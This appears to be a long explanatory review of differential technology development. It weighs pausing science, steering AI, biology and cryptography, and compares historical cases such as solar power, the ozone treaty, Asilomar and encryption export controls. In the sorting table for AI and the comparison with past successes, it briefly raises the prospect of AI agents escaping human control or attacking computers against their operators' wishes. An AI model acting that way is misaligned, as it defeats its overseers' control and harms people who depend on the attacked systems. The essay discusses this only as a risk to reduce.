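Clancy estimates what the world would lose if all science stopped for a year. Incomes would eventually be about 0.25 percent lower in every later year, and life expectancy would be about ten weeks shorter. He weighs these losses against the benefit of delaying one danger by a year, that science will soon let small groups engineer deadly viruses. In his preferred model, the pause is worthwhile only if the new viruses would kill more than about 0.12 percent of people a year.

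He takes the size of the danger from a forecasting tournament with 170 participants. About half were subject experts and half were "superforecasters", people with strong records on short-term questions. The superforecasters' answers imply a danger of about 0.002 percent a year, and the experts' answers imply about 0.04 percent. With either figure, the benefits of science outweigh the expected deaths.

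Extinction changes the calculation because it would also destroy the value of the future. If the experts are right, faster science does more harm than good for anyone who values the long-run future at more than roughly 100 to 500 years of today's global wellbeing. If the superforecasters are right, the threshold is roughly 20,000 to 100,000 years. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters and puts the chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk at about 6 percent. He admits that even at those odds, the expected losses could outweigh the expected gains. His calculation leaves out the danger of AI escaping human control, so it cannot settle how fast AI itself should advance.

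Delaying one technology usually sacrifices much less than delaying all of them. If a field provides a fiftieth of the benefits of science, delaying that field alone for a year loses about a fiftieth as much as a general pause. AI could be an exception because so much other research may come to depend on it. Delaying AI also hurts its customers, who lose 13 percent of the value of five years' services in one scenario from Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

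Clancy recommends separate policies for separate goals. Governments can support science in general and also pay for work that reduces particular risks, just as they can encourage economic growth while subsidising renewable energy.

### When steering works better than either change of speed

The argument about crossing a dangerous stretch treats technology as one quantity, so the only choice is how fast to advance it. Aschenbrenner's 2020 model separates safety from other goods, but *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, a post about possible extensions, notes that the model treats all consumer goods as equally risky and has no separate sectors for AI and biology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well lower pandemic risk more than any general change in the speed of progress.

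They illustrate the problem with a yearly risk that is the product of two numbers. One is a danger that grows with technology, and the other is the fraction of that danger that protection has not yet removed. Let the danger grow as the square root of 1 + *t*, where *t* is time, and let the unprotected fraction fall as 1/(1 + *t*)². Adding up the risk over all future time and converting it into a chance of survival gives the following results:

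| Case | Total accumulated risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.00 | 14 percent |
| Everything half as fast | 4.00 | 2 percent |
| Everything twice as fast | 1.00 | 37 percent |
| Only danger grows twice as fast | 2.57 | 8 percent |
| Only danger grows half as fast | 1.62 | 20 percent |
| Only protection improves twice as fast | 0.81 | 44 percent |

The chances are low because the example starts with a very high risk, so they are useful mainly for comparing the cases. Speeding everything up helps here, as the case for speed predicts. Speeding up protection alone helps more, because the world gets the same safeguards just as early and faces less danger at every date. Slowing everything down is the worst choice in the table, but slowing only the danger is better than doing nothing. Slowing one dangerous technology while the rest of science continues at its usual pace changes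 the direction of progress, so an AI company that cites the growth models to oppose a limit on its own systems is misusing them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say explicitly that their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies.

Changing the direction of progress loses this advantage if protective technology cannot advance without dangerous technology advancing too. A general slowdown may then be the best option if existing risks are low and people will learn a lot while they wait. General acceleration looks better if existing risks are high and further progress would provide ways to reduce them.

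The mathematician John von Neumann doubted that steering technological progress could work. In a 1955 essay that Clancy quotes, he argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". He wrote that attempts to keep military science secret succeed for perhaps five years. Clancy replies that a few years could be very valuable if AI is about to transform society.

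## Deciding which technologies to hasten and which to delay

Anyone who wants to change the order of inventions has to attempt the separation that von Neumann thought impossible. Sandbrink and colleagues make the task smaller by taking one risk at a time. Their approach comes down to four steps:

1. Name a specific risk.
2. List the technologies that affect it, and sort them into risk-increasing, safety, defensive and substitute technologies.
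3. Predict how the risk would change if each one arrived earlier or later.
4. Ask whether anybody can change when it arrives.

The first step is to name the risk, because the same technology can reduce one risk and increase another. Nuclear power is a substitute for coal when the concern is climate change, but it may increase the risk that nuclear weapons spread, because some of the fuel and expertise could be used in a weapons programme.

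### Sorting technologies into four kinds

A risk-increasing technology raises the chance of serious harm. Sandberg describes three kinds of technology that can lower that chance. A safety technology modifies the dangerous technology, as when a coal plant captures its carbon dioxide. A defensive technology leaves the dangerous one as it is and protects people from it, as a vaccine does. A substitute technology provides similar benefits with less risk, like the chemicals that replaced ozone-destroying ones in refrigerators.

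The line between defensive and safety technologies can be blurry. Sandberg counts seat belts and airbags as defensive because the basic technology of the car stays the same, but someone who thinks of the belt as part of the car would call it a safety technology. The distinction matters most when the maker of the dangerous technology won't cooperate, because a safety technology works only if whoever builds or runs the dangerous technology adopts it, whereas other people can often adopt a defence on their own.

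Suppose the risk is that someone releases an engineered virus, deliberately or by accident. Most of Sandberg's biological examples then sort as follows:

| Kind | Technology | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Experiments that make dangerous viruses spread more easily | They create viruses that could escape and methods that others could misuse |
| Safety | Better checks on orders for synthetic DNA | Suppliers are less likely to make parts of a dangerous virus unknowingly |
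| Safety | Weak points built into laboratory viruses | An escaped virus is easier to stop |
| Defensive | Vaccines that work against a whole class of viruses | People have protection against variants nobody has seen yet |
| Substitute | Animal vaccines that do not rely on a spreading virus | Animals gain immunity without anyone releasing a virus that spreads by itself |

A technology's place in the table can change. Checking DNA orders works because laboratories buy their DNA from suppliers. Once laboratories can make DNA themselves with a benchtop machine, the check has to move into the machine. Protective technologies can also create risks. Biologists can give a modified organism a different genetic code so that it can't pass its genes to wild relatives. The new code may also make the organism resistant to viruses, which could help it outcompete those relatives if it escaped. Sandberg therefore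 adds the condition that people must be able to make the protective technology safe too.

For AI, suppose the risk is that an agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, breaks into computers that people depend on. It might do this on a criminal's orders or against its operator's wishes. A possible sorting is:

| Kind | Technology | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Agents that can carry out a whole break-in without help | More people can attack, and an agent that escapes control can do more damage |
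| Safety | Training that makes agents reliably refuse such work | The same agent is less likely to attack |
| Defensive | Software that repairs flaws and shuts out intruders | Attacks fail more often, whoever built the agent |
| Substitute | Coding tools that cannot act on outside computers | Programmers get some of the same help with less danger |

The substitute is the weakest entry in this table. Sandberg notes that restricting what a machine can do works for some purposes, such as keeping an industrial robot away from workers, but rules out many of the most valuable uses of AI. A self-driving car, for example, has to go where people are. He thinks people want AI too much to give it up, so he puts most of his hope in safety technology, especially methods for giving AI systems motives that make them behave well.

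The last step is to ask whether anyone can change a technology's timing. According to Sandberg, extra money speeds up a field most when few people work on it and they already have a basic method to improve. He regards an unglamorous topic as a good sign, presumably because other funders have passed it over. In some fields, researchers learn much more from the first studies than from later ones, so a small early grant can achieve a lot. Other technologies need years of investment before they progress quickly, and a small grant may achieve nothing visible. Delay is easiest where one authority makes the decision. It also works better on research than on illegal use, because researchers mostly work in the open and need funding, while criminals are already breaking the law.

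### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem that affects steps 3 and 4 together. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a city could easily have planned its streets to avoid traffic jams when cars were rare, but few people saw the need. A century later, everyone sees the need, but changing the streets would require moving buildings.

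Even specialists whose job is to spot dangers can miss them. In the 1960s Pyotr Ufimtsev worked in the Soviet Union on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, so he published it. American engineers translated his book and used it in designing the stealth bomber.

Sandberg thinks prediction is more reliable under any of three conditions:

- **The danger comes from a defining feature.** Physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than earlier bombs before anyone had built one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones.
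- **The technology improves gradually.** People could foresee that better language models would help scammers, because each model extended what earlier ones could do.
- **The technology spreads slowly.** Engineers had decades to study car crashes while they were improving the car.

Frontier AI meets these conditions only in part. Many of its abilities improve along trackable trends, but a new model can reach millions of users within days. Sandberg also singles out general-purpose technologies as hard to predict because they have many indirect effects.

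In an early version of their paper, Sandbrink and colleagues reply that the strategy "may still be usefully applied even late in the diffusion" of a harmful technology. Solar power is an example that supports this claim. Coal had powered industry for well over a century before governments paid heavily for alternatives, and those alternatives are still reducing the harm. Defensive and substitute technologies suit late use because they don't require redesigning the dangerous technology. Safety technologies are less suitable because they have to be added to machines already in service.

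The reply is strongest for harms that build up slowly. Each year of burning less coal prevents some warming, even after a century of burning too much. If the harm comes in a single catastrophe, a protection that arrives afterwards can't help the people who died in it. Collingridge himself advised choosing technologies and making decisions that people can easily correct later. This requires them to keep the means of responding to a harm, but not to foresee which harm will occur.

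### Attack, defence and d/acc

Many technologies help both attackers and defenders. A program that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or a thief exploit them. The risk depends on the balance of offence and defence, meaning how much an attacker has to spend to overcome a given amount of protection. If a bank spends $1 million on security and a thief can defeat it for $10,000, the balance favours the thief.

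A tool that halves the cost of finding software flaws for both a bank and a thief can still help one more than the other. The bank has to repair every serious flaw, while the thief may need only one, but the bank can inspect its own code before anyone else sees it. A funder therefore has to ask who will get the tool first and who can act faster on what it finds. If the tool will exist anyway, the only thing anyone can still change about the timing may be how long defenders have it before attackers do.

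Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed generally favouring defensive technologies in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called this approach d/acc, adapting the name of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement whose supporters want technology to advance as fast as possible. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. Buterin would hasten technologies that make people harder to attack, such as those that clean indoor air to protect against disease or strengthen computer security. He treats protection against misinformation separately from computer security because people often disagree about which claims are false, but mostly agree on who the attacker is when someone steals a password.

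Buterin prefers decentralisation because he worries about concentrated power. Where attack is easy, people need a strong authority to protect them, and that authority may abuse its position. Smaller communities can look after themselves if defence is easy, as Switzerland's mountains have helped it to do. Buterin sees the concentrated power that Bostrom's surveillance and global governance would require as a serious danger in its own right.

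Whether d/acc is enough depends on whether a good defence exists for each danger. Cleaner air protects against both natural and engineered viruses, and a school can install filters without anyone's permission. Nobody knows of a comparable defence against a hostile superintelligence. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin accepted that defences might not be ready if superintelligence came within a few years, and considered legal liability and a temporary worldwide cut in available compute.

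Defence and decentralisation can also conflict. Checks on DNA orders protect people only if nearly every supplier makes them, which probably requires a central rule. Giving everyone an AI system that finds software flaws would decentralise defence, but it would also equip attackers. In such cases, a funder who wants both has to decide which matters more.

### Getting protection into use

A vaccine or other safeguard protects people only once it is in use, so a funder who looks only at invention dates could wrongly think a problem is solved. Suppose researchers invent a safeguard in 2039, a year before the dangerous technology arrives. If hospitals, companies or governments need six years to adopt the safeguard, most people will remain exposed until 2045.

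Sandberg draws on rules for when technology can fix a social problem. The fix should act directly on the cause, people should be able to agree on whether it works, and the research should improve an existing core technology. He adds that a good protective technology should be simple, become cheap and spread easily. A cheap vaccine that needs no refrigeration may therefore save more lives than a slightly more effective one that few clinics can store.

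Some harm will still get through. Societal resilience is a society's ability to keep working during an attack or accident and recover afterwards. A hospital that can treat patients from paper records is more resilient than one that has to close when its computers fail. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience "the most neglected component" of the defences against AI risks and want to make it central. They expect highly capable AI models to remain widely available. If so, people can't rely only on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) or on keeping the models from those who would misuse them, because one failure would leave everyone unprotected.

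Resilience also requires less foresight than most protection does. Paper records help whether the computers failed because of a criminal, an AI system or a flood. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can gain valuable time, but they criticise people who treat slowing capabilities as the main way to keep society safe. Their case is strongest for harms that a society can survive. Paper records are no help after a catastrophe that nobody survives, so people who mainly fear extinction have reason to put prevention first.

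How much time there is to build resilience depends on how fast people adopt AI. Two of the same researchers had argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025 that people adopt a powerful technology much more slowly than inventors improve it, which would give institutions time to prepare. But Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming part of how America's critical infrastructure works, meaning the systems such as power and water that other services depend on, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. Both accounts may be right, since a few industries can adopt AI quickly even if adoption is slow on average. If power grids are among the fast adopters, safeguards there deserve priority.

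### Who does the sorting

People who sort technologies into those to hasten and those to delay often gain or lose from the result. Sandberg notes that established industries have long tried to restrict their competitors in the name of the public interest, as the dairy industry did with margarine. An AI company could benefit if officials classed its products as defensive and a rival's freely downloadable models as risk-increasing. Critics of the industry have interests too, and Kapoor and colleagues argued for resilience while announcing a new non-profit that will study it. A funder should want to hear their argument from others as well, though their interest is no reason to dismiss it.

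Governments also have mixed motives. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) gathers intelligence from foreign communications and protects American ones. A weakness in widely used encryption may help it gather intelligence but make American communications harder to protect.

Using several independent evaluators makes it harder for one interest group to decide which technologies to hasten or delay. Sandberg also observes that people who disagree about whether a technology is harmful often disagree less about what would make it safer. A proposal to fund protection can therefore win support from both supporters and opponents of a ban. This advantage largely disappears when the money is taken from another group's budget, because that group then has a reason to dispute which technologies count as protective.

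### A hard case: AI that finds software flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model so they can find flaws in important software. The project gives defenders a head start, and Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws it reports to open-source maintainers, so outsiders can check part of the result.

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has tracked the ledger. The table's September figures come from his *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). The November figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), except the count of reports still awaiting a fix, which comes from Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

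| | Early September 2026 | Early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that Anthropic says it found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Entries in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

In two months Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded only 15 more fixes. By November the fixes came to about 0.6 percent of all findings. That percentage makes the maintainers look slower than they are, because about four-fifths of the findings had not reached the ledger. Of the flaws listed in the ledger as fixed or awaiting a fix, maintainers had fixed about 4 percent, down from 9 percent in September. Many of the newer reports had been with them for only a few weeks. The ledger can also lag, since Anthropic did not update it between late May and early September.

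Checking reports also takes time. Anthropic says 94.2 percent of its findings are real. Yet according to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Some of the 19 may still have described ordinary bugs, but someone had to read each one to find out. Reports improve security only if someone reads them, and an AI system can produce them faster than volunteers can read them.

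These figures leave out a large part of the project. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's count with Anthropic's data and concluded that only some of the criticism holds. When a partner such as Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own software and quietly repairs it, the flaw never appears in the ledger. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws for Glasswing, more than three times the number VulnCheck examined. Large companies have paid staff to make repairs, so their record is probably better than the volunteers', but outsiders cannot measure it. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws and Anthropic sells the models that find them, so both have a stake in the dispute.

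An invented example shows how many flaws defenders need to repair. Suppose attackers can find 50 flaws in a program by hand, and a new AI tool finds those 50 and 250 more. Defenders get the tool first and repair some of the 300 before attackers get a similar one.

| Share repaired before attackers get the tool | Flaws left for attackers |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | 300 |
| 4 percent | 288 |
| 50 percent | 150 |
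| 83 percent | 50 |
| 95 percent | 15 |

Defenders must repair more than 83 percent to be better off than if nobody had ever built the tool. But every repair is a gain compared with a world in which attackers get the tool on the same date and defenders have no head start. This second comparison is the fair one for Glasswing if other developers would soon have built similar models anyway. The first is more appropriate if Anthropic's work on such models brought the attackers' tool forward by years.

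The duplicates are weak evidence that attackers could find the same flaws. Some may be flaws that somebody else had already reported, but others may be two of Anthropic's own reports about a single flaw. So far, there is little public evidence that attackers have used the flaws. VulnCheck traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about half a percent of the year's total, and identified only two that attackers had exploited. But attackers may keep a useful flaw secret for a long time, and they can still use the flaws that nobody has repaired.

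Defenders of open-source software have therefore found many more flaws than they have fixed. In October Anthropic reorganised access into three tiers to reach more defenders. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that security experts welcomed faster discovery but called repair the real bottleneck. Judging by the November figures, funding maintainers, or AI tools that write and test repairs, would probably protect more people than finding another 10,000 flaws.

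### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

Encryption keeps messages and payments secret by relying on math problems too hard for an eavesdropper to solve. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had discovered that some of the cryptographic methods used to secure the internet are weaker than people had thought. The flaws are mathematical, so they existed long before anyone noticed them. The companies told the US government first, restricted access to the findings, and have not published their methods.

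Defenders were in a better position here than in the software case, because cryptographers had already designed replacements to resist quantum computers. This post-quantum cryptography relies on different mathematics, and the newly found weaknesses do not affect the US standards for it. The NSA was already pressing for the switch in autumn 2026 because of the quantum threat. The defence people had hastened against quantum computers also turned out to protect them from these weaknesses, which few had expected.

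But many organisations had not yet adopted post-quantum cryptography. On December 2 the NSA told the operators of America's most sensitive networks to speed up the switch immediately. The next day, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that American, British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies were making a similar appeal. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027.

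The NSA described the discoveries, together with quantum computers, as a "significant threat". In a separate joint statement, government agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", according to EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). The two statements are compatible, because a danger several years away is already urgent if fixing it takes that long.

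Switching to new encryption is even more urgent because adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. Suppose a ministry's messages have to stay secret for ten years, and an adversary will be able to break the old encryption in five. A message sent today with the old encryption will become readable five years too soon. Switching in six months instead of three years would reduce the further messages exposed from three years' worth to six months' worth, though it would not protect those the adversary has already collected.

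The same problem is harder to fix in equipment. Many devices contain built-in codes for checking that a software update is genuine, and their owners may be unable to replace those codes later. As DiMolfetta explains in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (2026), some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure in future. This is the Collingridge dilemma in a single purchase, since the buyer can cheaply choose a better device beforehand but may have to replace the whole device afterwards.

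The NSA's remedy resembles Collingridge's. It wants systems to have enough memory and processing power to adopt new encryption methods as the old ones fail, an ability known as cryptographic agility. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that this agility is a better measure of readiness than confidence in any single method, particularly because researchers expect attacks to improve.

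Whether the discoveries helped defenders depends on who else would have made them, and when. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The two companies succeeded separately within a few months, which suggests that a capable rival could do the same, although they have not said whether they found the same weaknesses. If a hostile government would have made the discoveries a year later, defenders gained a year to act. If nobody else would have made them for a decade, the companies created a secret that someone might now steal, and by announcing their success they told every rival that there was something to find.

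The first possibility seems more likely, given how quickly other developers have been catching up with the leading models. So defenders probably gained, but only those who use the time to switch to the new encryption. A bank that finishes switching in 2027 may be safe before anyone can exploit the weaknesses, while a hospital whose equipment cannot accept the new encryption is no safer than before, and more people now know that the old encryption has a flaw.

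## What past attempts to steer technology achieved

The switch to new encryption has only begun, but people have tried to steer other technologies for decades, long enough to compare results. For each attempt, it helps to know what people sped up or delayed, how they did it, how much difference they made, and whether the risk fell. How much difference they made is hardest to establish, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the attempt.

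### Solar power

Governments hastened solar power by funding research and subsidising buyers while panels were still expensive. At first they worried mainly that fossil fuels would run out, according to Sandberg, and pollution and climate change became strong motives later. Subsidised purchases helped lower the price because manufacturers get better at making panels as they make more of them. The price has fallen by about 20 percent each time total shipments have doubled, so three doublings cut it roughly in half. Subsidies support sales during the early doublings, and the lower price then attracts buyers who need no subsidy.

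Electricity from new large solar plants cost 89 percent less in 2025 than in 2010, according to *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026). After adjusting for inflation, the cost of a megawatt hour, roughly a month's electricity for an American home, fell from about $400 to $44. More than 90 percent of the large renewable projects that opened in 2025 produced power more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant could.

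Subsidies for buyers explain only part of the fall in solar prices. The price of solar modules dropped by about two-thirds between 2022 and 2024. Dardour and colleagues attribute this mainly to Chinese manufacturers, who built so many factories that competition pushed prices close to the cost of production. Without public support, solar power would almost certainly have become cheap later, but we can't tell from falling prices alone how many years later.

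Renewable power avoided about 8.4 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2025. Solar and wind subsidies account for only part of this, because the total includes old hydroelectric dams. The world still emits more than four times as much from fossil fuels each year, and carbon dioxide accumulates in the air. The risk from climate change is therefore lower than it would have been, but still rising.

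### The ozone layer

Manufacturers once widely used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to halve production and use by 1998, and they strengthened this to a complete ban in 1990 and 1992. Within a decade of the original treaty, production and use had fallen by more than 80 percent.

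A common explanation is that companies already had substitutes, so the treaty cost them little. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2021) tested this by counting patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 promising substitutes and comparing them with those on chemicals that had similar industrial uses but no connection to ozone. After the treaty, patents on the substitutes rose by 400 percent and articles by 500 percent relative to the comparison group. A second statistical method gave smaller increases of about 135 and 180 percent.

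After governments signed, patents on the substitutes rose gradually over several years. This suggests that companies had not been hiding finished substitutes, which they would have rushed to patent. Chemists had known the molecules on paper for decades, but they still had to find out whether the substitutes were poisonous and how to make existing equipment work with them.

Dugoua knows of no public programme that paid specifically for research on CFC substitutes. The restriction on CFCs seems to have sped up their development by itself. Governments threatened to restrict trade with countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, so companies expected the market for CFCs to shrink everywhere. The companies' research then made further cuts cheaper, which made it easier for governments to agree on a full ban.

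If current policies continue, scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica and by about 2040 over most of the world, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to this recovery. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole among the smallest in decades. In 2026, unusual winds produced the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 9.6 million square miles. The atmospheric scientist Paul Newman estimates, in a statement from the US agency NOAA (2026), that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the chemicals had still been at their 2000 level.

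Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. CFCs were greenhouse gases too, and the treaty has reduced warming overall. In 2016 governments agreed to phase down HFCs as well. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that this agreement will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

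### Restraint in biology

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Some feared that a modified gut bacterium might escape and spread cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with safeguards matched to the danger. The safeguards included a safety technology, bacteria weakened so that they would be unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

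The general halt lasted about seven months, though stricter limits on some experiments lasted longer. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as researchers found less danger than they had feared. No known epidemic has come from this work, but that is weak evidence that Asilomar prevented one, since most of the experiments were probably fairly safe anyway. The halt gave biologists time to find this out, and they lost little by waiting.

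In October 2014 the US government paused new grants for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals or better at spreading among them. Francis Collins, who then led NIH, said the pause had stopped 21 projects and that the agency later allowed ten of them to continue. In December 2017 officials lifted the pause and began reviewing such projects case by case.

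Nobody can tell from the outcome whether the pause lowered the risk of a pandemic. If the paused experiments would have had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of starting one, stopping them for three years removed a risk of about 0.3 percent. That could easily justify the delay, given how many people a pandemic can kill, but the experiments would almost certainly not have started one in those three years even without the pause.

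The United States Government (2026) returned to the question in July 2026 with a policy that prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a biological agent more harmful in ways that could seriously damage society. The policy does not cover privately funded work, which would need new legislation, and it mostly exempts research done only on computers. The trade publication Infection Control Today (2026) reports that scientists have long argued that gain-of-function studies guide vaccine development and help people prepare for outbreaks. If they are right, the policy will also delay some protection against disease.

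In 1996 Congress barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos, but embryonic stem cell research continued with other money. Private funders supported it, and some US states paid for it to keep scientists from moving abroad. Sandberg notes that the field is still active in the United States and elsewhere.

### The failed attempt to contain encryption

In the 1990s the US government tried to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad, because officials feared that criminals and hostile states would use it. Sandberg explains that the export controls largely failed because people could copy code easily and trade over the internet was growing. Supporters of PGP, an encryption program, printed its source code in books, which volunteers abroad scanned into computers. The government dropped most of the controls in 2000.

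The controls also did lasting damage. To comply with them, American companies sold deliberately weakened encryption to foreign customers. In 2015, fifteen years after officials gave up trying to delay the technology, researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the weakened encryption, and that attackers could trick some browsers into using it. Encryption protects payments and medical records, so this left ordinary users exposed.

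### Comparing substitutes with restraint

Developing substitutes for harmful products has a better record than holding back research. Solar panels and replacements for CFCs displaced harmful products on a measurable scale. Holding back biological research delayed it by between several months and three years, and nobody has shown how much risk this removed.

This difference comes partly from the problems themselves. Coal and CFCs were already doing harm, so people could see the harm shrink or grow more slowly. The biologists wanted to prevent rare accidents, so even if they had succeeded completely, there would have been no accidents to count.

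In the ozone case, CFC production collapsed because companies had a good substitute and governments limited CFCs at the same time. Most governments subsidised solar power but did much less to restrict coal, oil and gas, and fossil-fuel use has not collapsed. Among these cases, the most effective approach was to restrict a harmful product already in use while companies developed a replacement.

Restraint can still be the better choice when no substitute exists. Researchers can stop an experiment within days, whereas solar power took decades to become cheap. A pause also achieves more if people use it to make the research safer, as the biologists did when they developed weakened bacteria.

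### How AI compares with the successes

The two substitution cases had several advantages, though not all of the same ones:

| Condition | CFCs | Fossil-fuel electricity | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can measure the harm | Yes | Yes | Only some harms |
| A substitute does the same job | Yes, after further research | Largely | Only for some uses |
| There are few producers | Yes | No | Yes, but many people can copy a released model |
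| Countries or companies lose by refusing to switch | Yes, through trade penalties | Often, because solar power is cheaper | Usually not |

Scientists can measure ozone from the ground and from balloons, so governments could check whether the Montreal Protocol was working. People can count some harms from AI, such as computer break-ins that used a particular model, but they have no comparable way to measure the chance that a future system escapes human control. A government could therefore spend heavily on AI safety for years without knowing whether that risk had fallen.

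A dangerous technology is easier to replace when a substitute does the same job. People who buy refrigerators want cold food and don't care which chemical keeps it cold. With AI, customers often want the dangerous property itself. For example, an agent that can run a company's computer network without help has many of the skills needed to attack one. Narrower tools can replace AI agents for only some jobs. For the other jobs, people will have to make the agents themselves safe. The closest precedent for this is the weakened bacteria of the 1970s, which let researchers continue most of their work.

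A small number of companies train frontier AI, and they need large data centres that are expensive and hard to hide. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work under such conditions, and tend to fail when people can develop a technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor. Training a frontier model is therefore more like making CFCs. A finished model is more like encryption software, because once someone has published or stolen it, others can copy it almost for free. Governments have a much better chance of controlling a model before its release.

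Solar power spread even though power companies burn coal and gas at thousands of plants, because each customer could choose the cheaper option without waiting for others to do the same. Having few producers matters most when governments want to restrict a technology. An AI safety method that also made systems cheaper or more reliable could spread as solar power did, even if there were many AI developers.

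Under the Montreal Protocol, a chemical company that switched away from CFCs did not have to fear that a competitor would keep selling them freely. An AI company that delays a product to make it safer, however, may lose customers to a rival. A binding rule for all developers could remove this disadvantage, which is one reason some people propose slowing AI by agreement.

Agreeing to ban a technology is harder when many people want it. Sandberg thinks bans on human reproductive cloning succeeded because hardly anyone wanted it. Governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them in battle, and interest in them appears to have stayed low. AI, by contrast, attracts enormous investment, and governments see it as a source of military and economic power. Even the more successful bans on Sandberg's list have not been completely effective. That is tolerable for a refrigerant,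 but it might not be for an AI system that could cause a catastrophe on its own.

### Why famous successes are a poor sample

People who write about steering technology choose cases that worked. Dugoua (2025) calls the ozone treaty one of the "rare success stories" of global environmental cooperation. Her comparison is good evidence that this treaty hastened substitutes, but it can't show how often treaties do so, because she did not study a representative sample.

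Solar power is a selected case too. Dardour and colleagues report the change in the cost of electricity from seven renewable technologies between 2010 and 2025:

| Technology | Change in cost |
|---|---|
| Solar panels | −89 percent |
| Concentrated solar power | −72 percent |
| Onshore wind | −71 percent |
| Offshore wind | −63 percent |
| Bioenergy | −3 percent |
| Hydropower | +41 percent |
| Geothermal | +53 percent |

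A funder who picked one of the seven technologies at random in 2010 had a four in seven chance of seeing its cost fall sharply. Hydropower and geothermal costs rose, but they depend heavily on the site, so the increases do not mean that engineers got worse at building the plants. Still, anyone who looks only at solar panels will expect too much from supporting a new technology.

Governments also choose which problems to cooperate on. Some economic theories predict that countries sign environmental treaties only when complying is cheap, which would mean that the signed treaties are mostly the easy ones. Dugoua replies that when the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987, companies only expected substitutes to be affordable and still had to do the research to make them so. Even on her account, the original protocol set targets that industry thought feasible. AI developers do not yet know what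 it would take to make a superintelligence safe, so they may be unable to agree on a similarly realistic first target.

Other popular examples are weak for different reasons. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme probably brought nuclear weapons and moon landings forward by a decade or more, but Sandberg notes that rivalry between powerful states drove both, and each used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. Few safety projects can expect that much money. He also doubts the story that the Ottoman Empire banned printing for three centuries, because there is little evidence for a comprehensive ban.

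The historical sample may also leave out successes. If a funder quietly turned down a dangerous project and nobody else pursued it, historians may never hear of it. Failures that ended in human extinction are missing because nobody would have survived to record them. A long list of past recoveries therefore gives little reassurance about a risk that people could face only once.

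## Judging whether a research project helps safety more than capabilities

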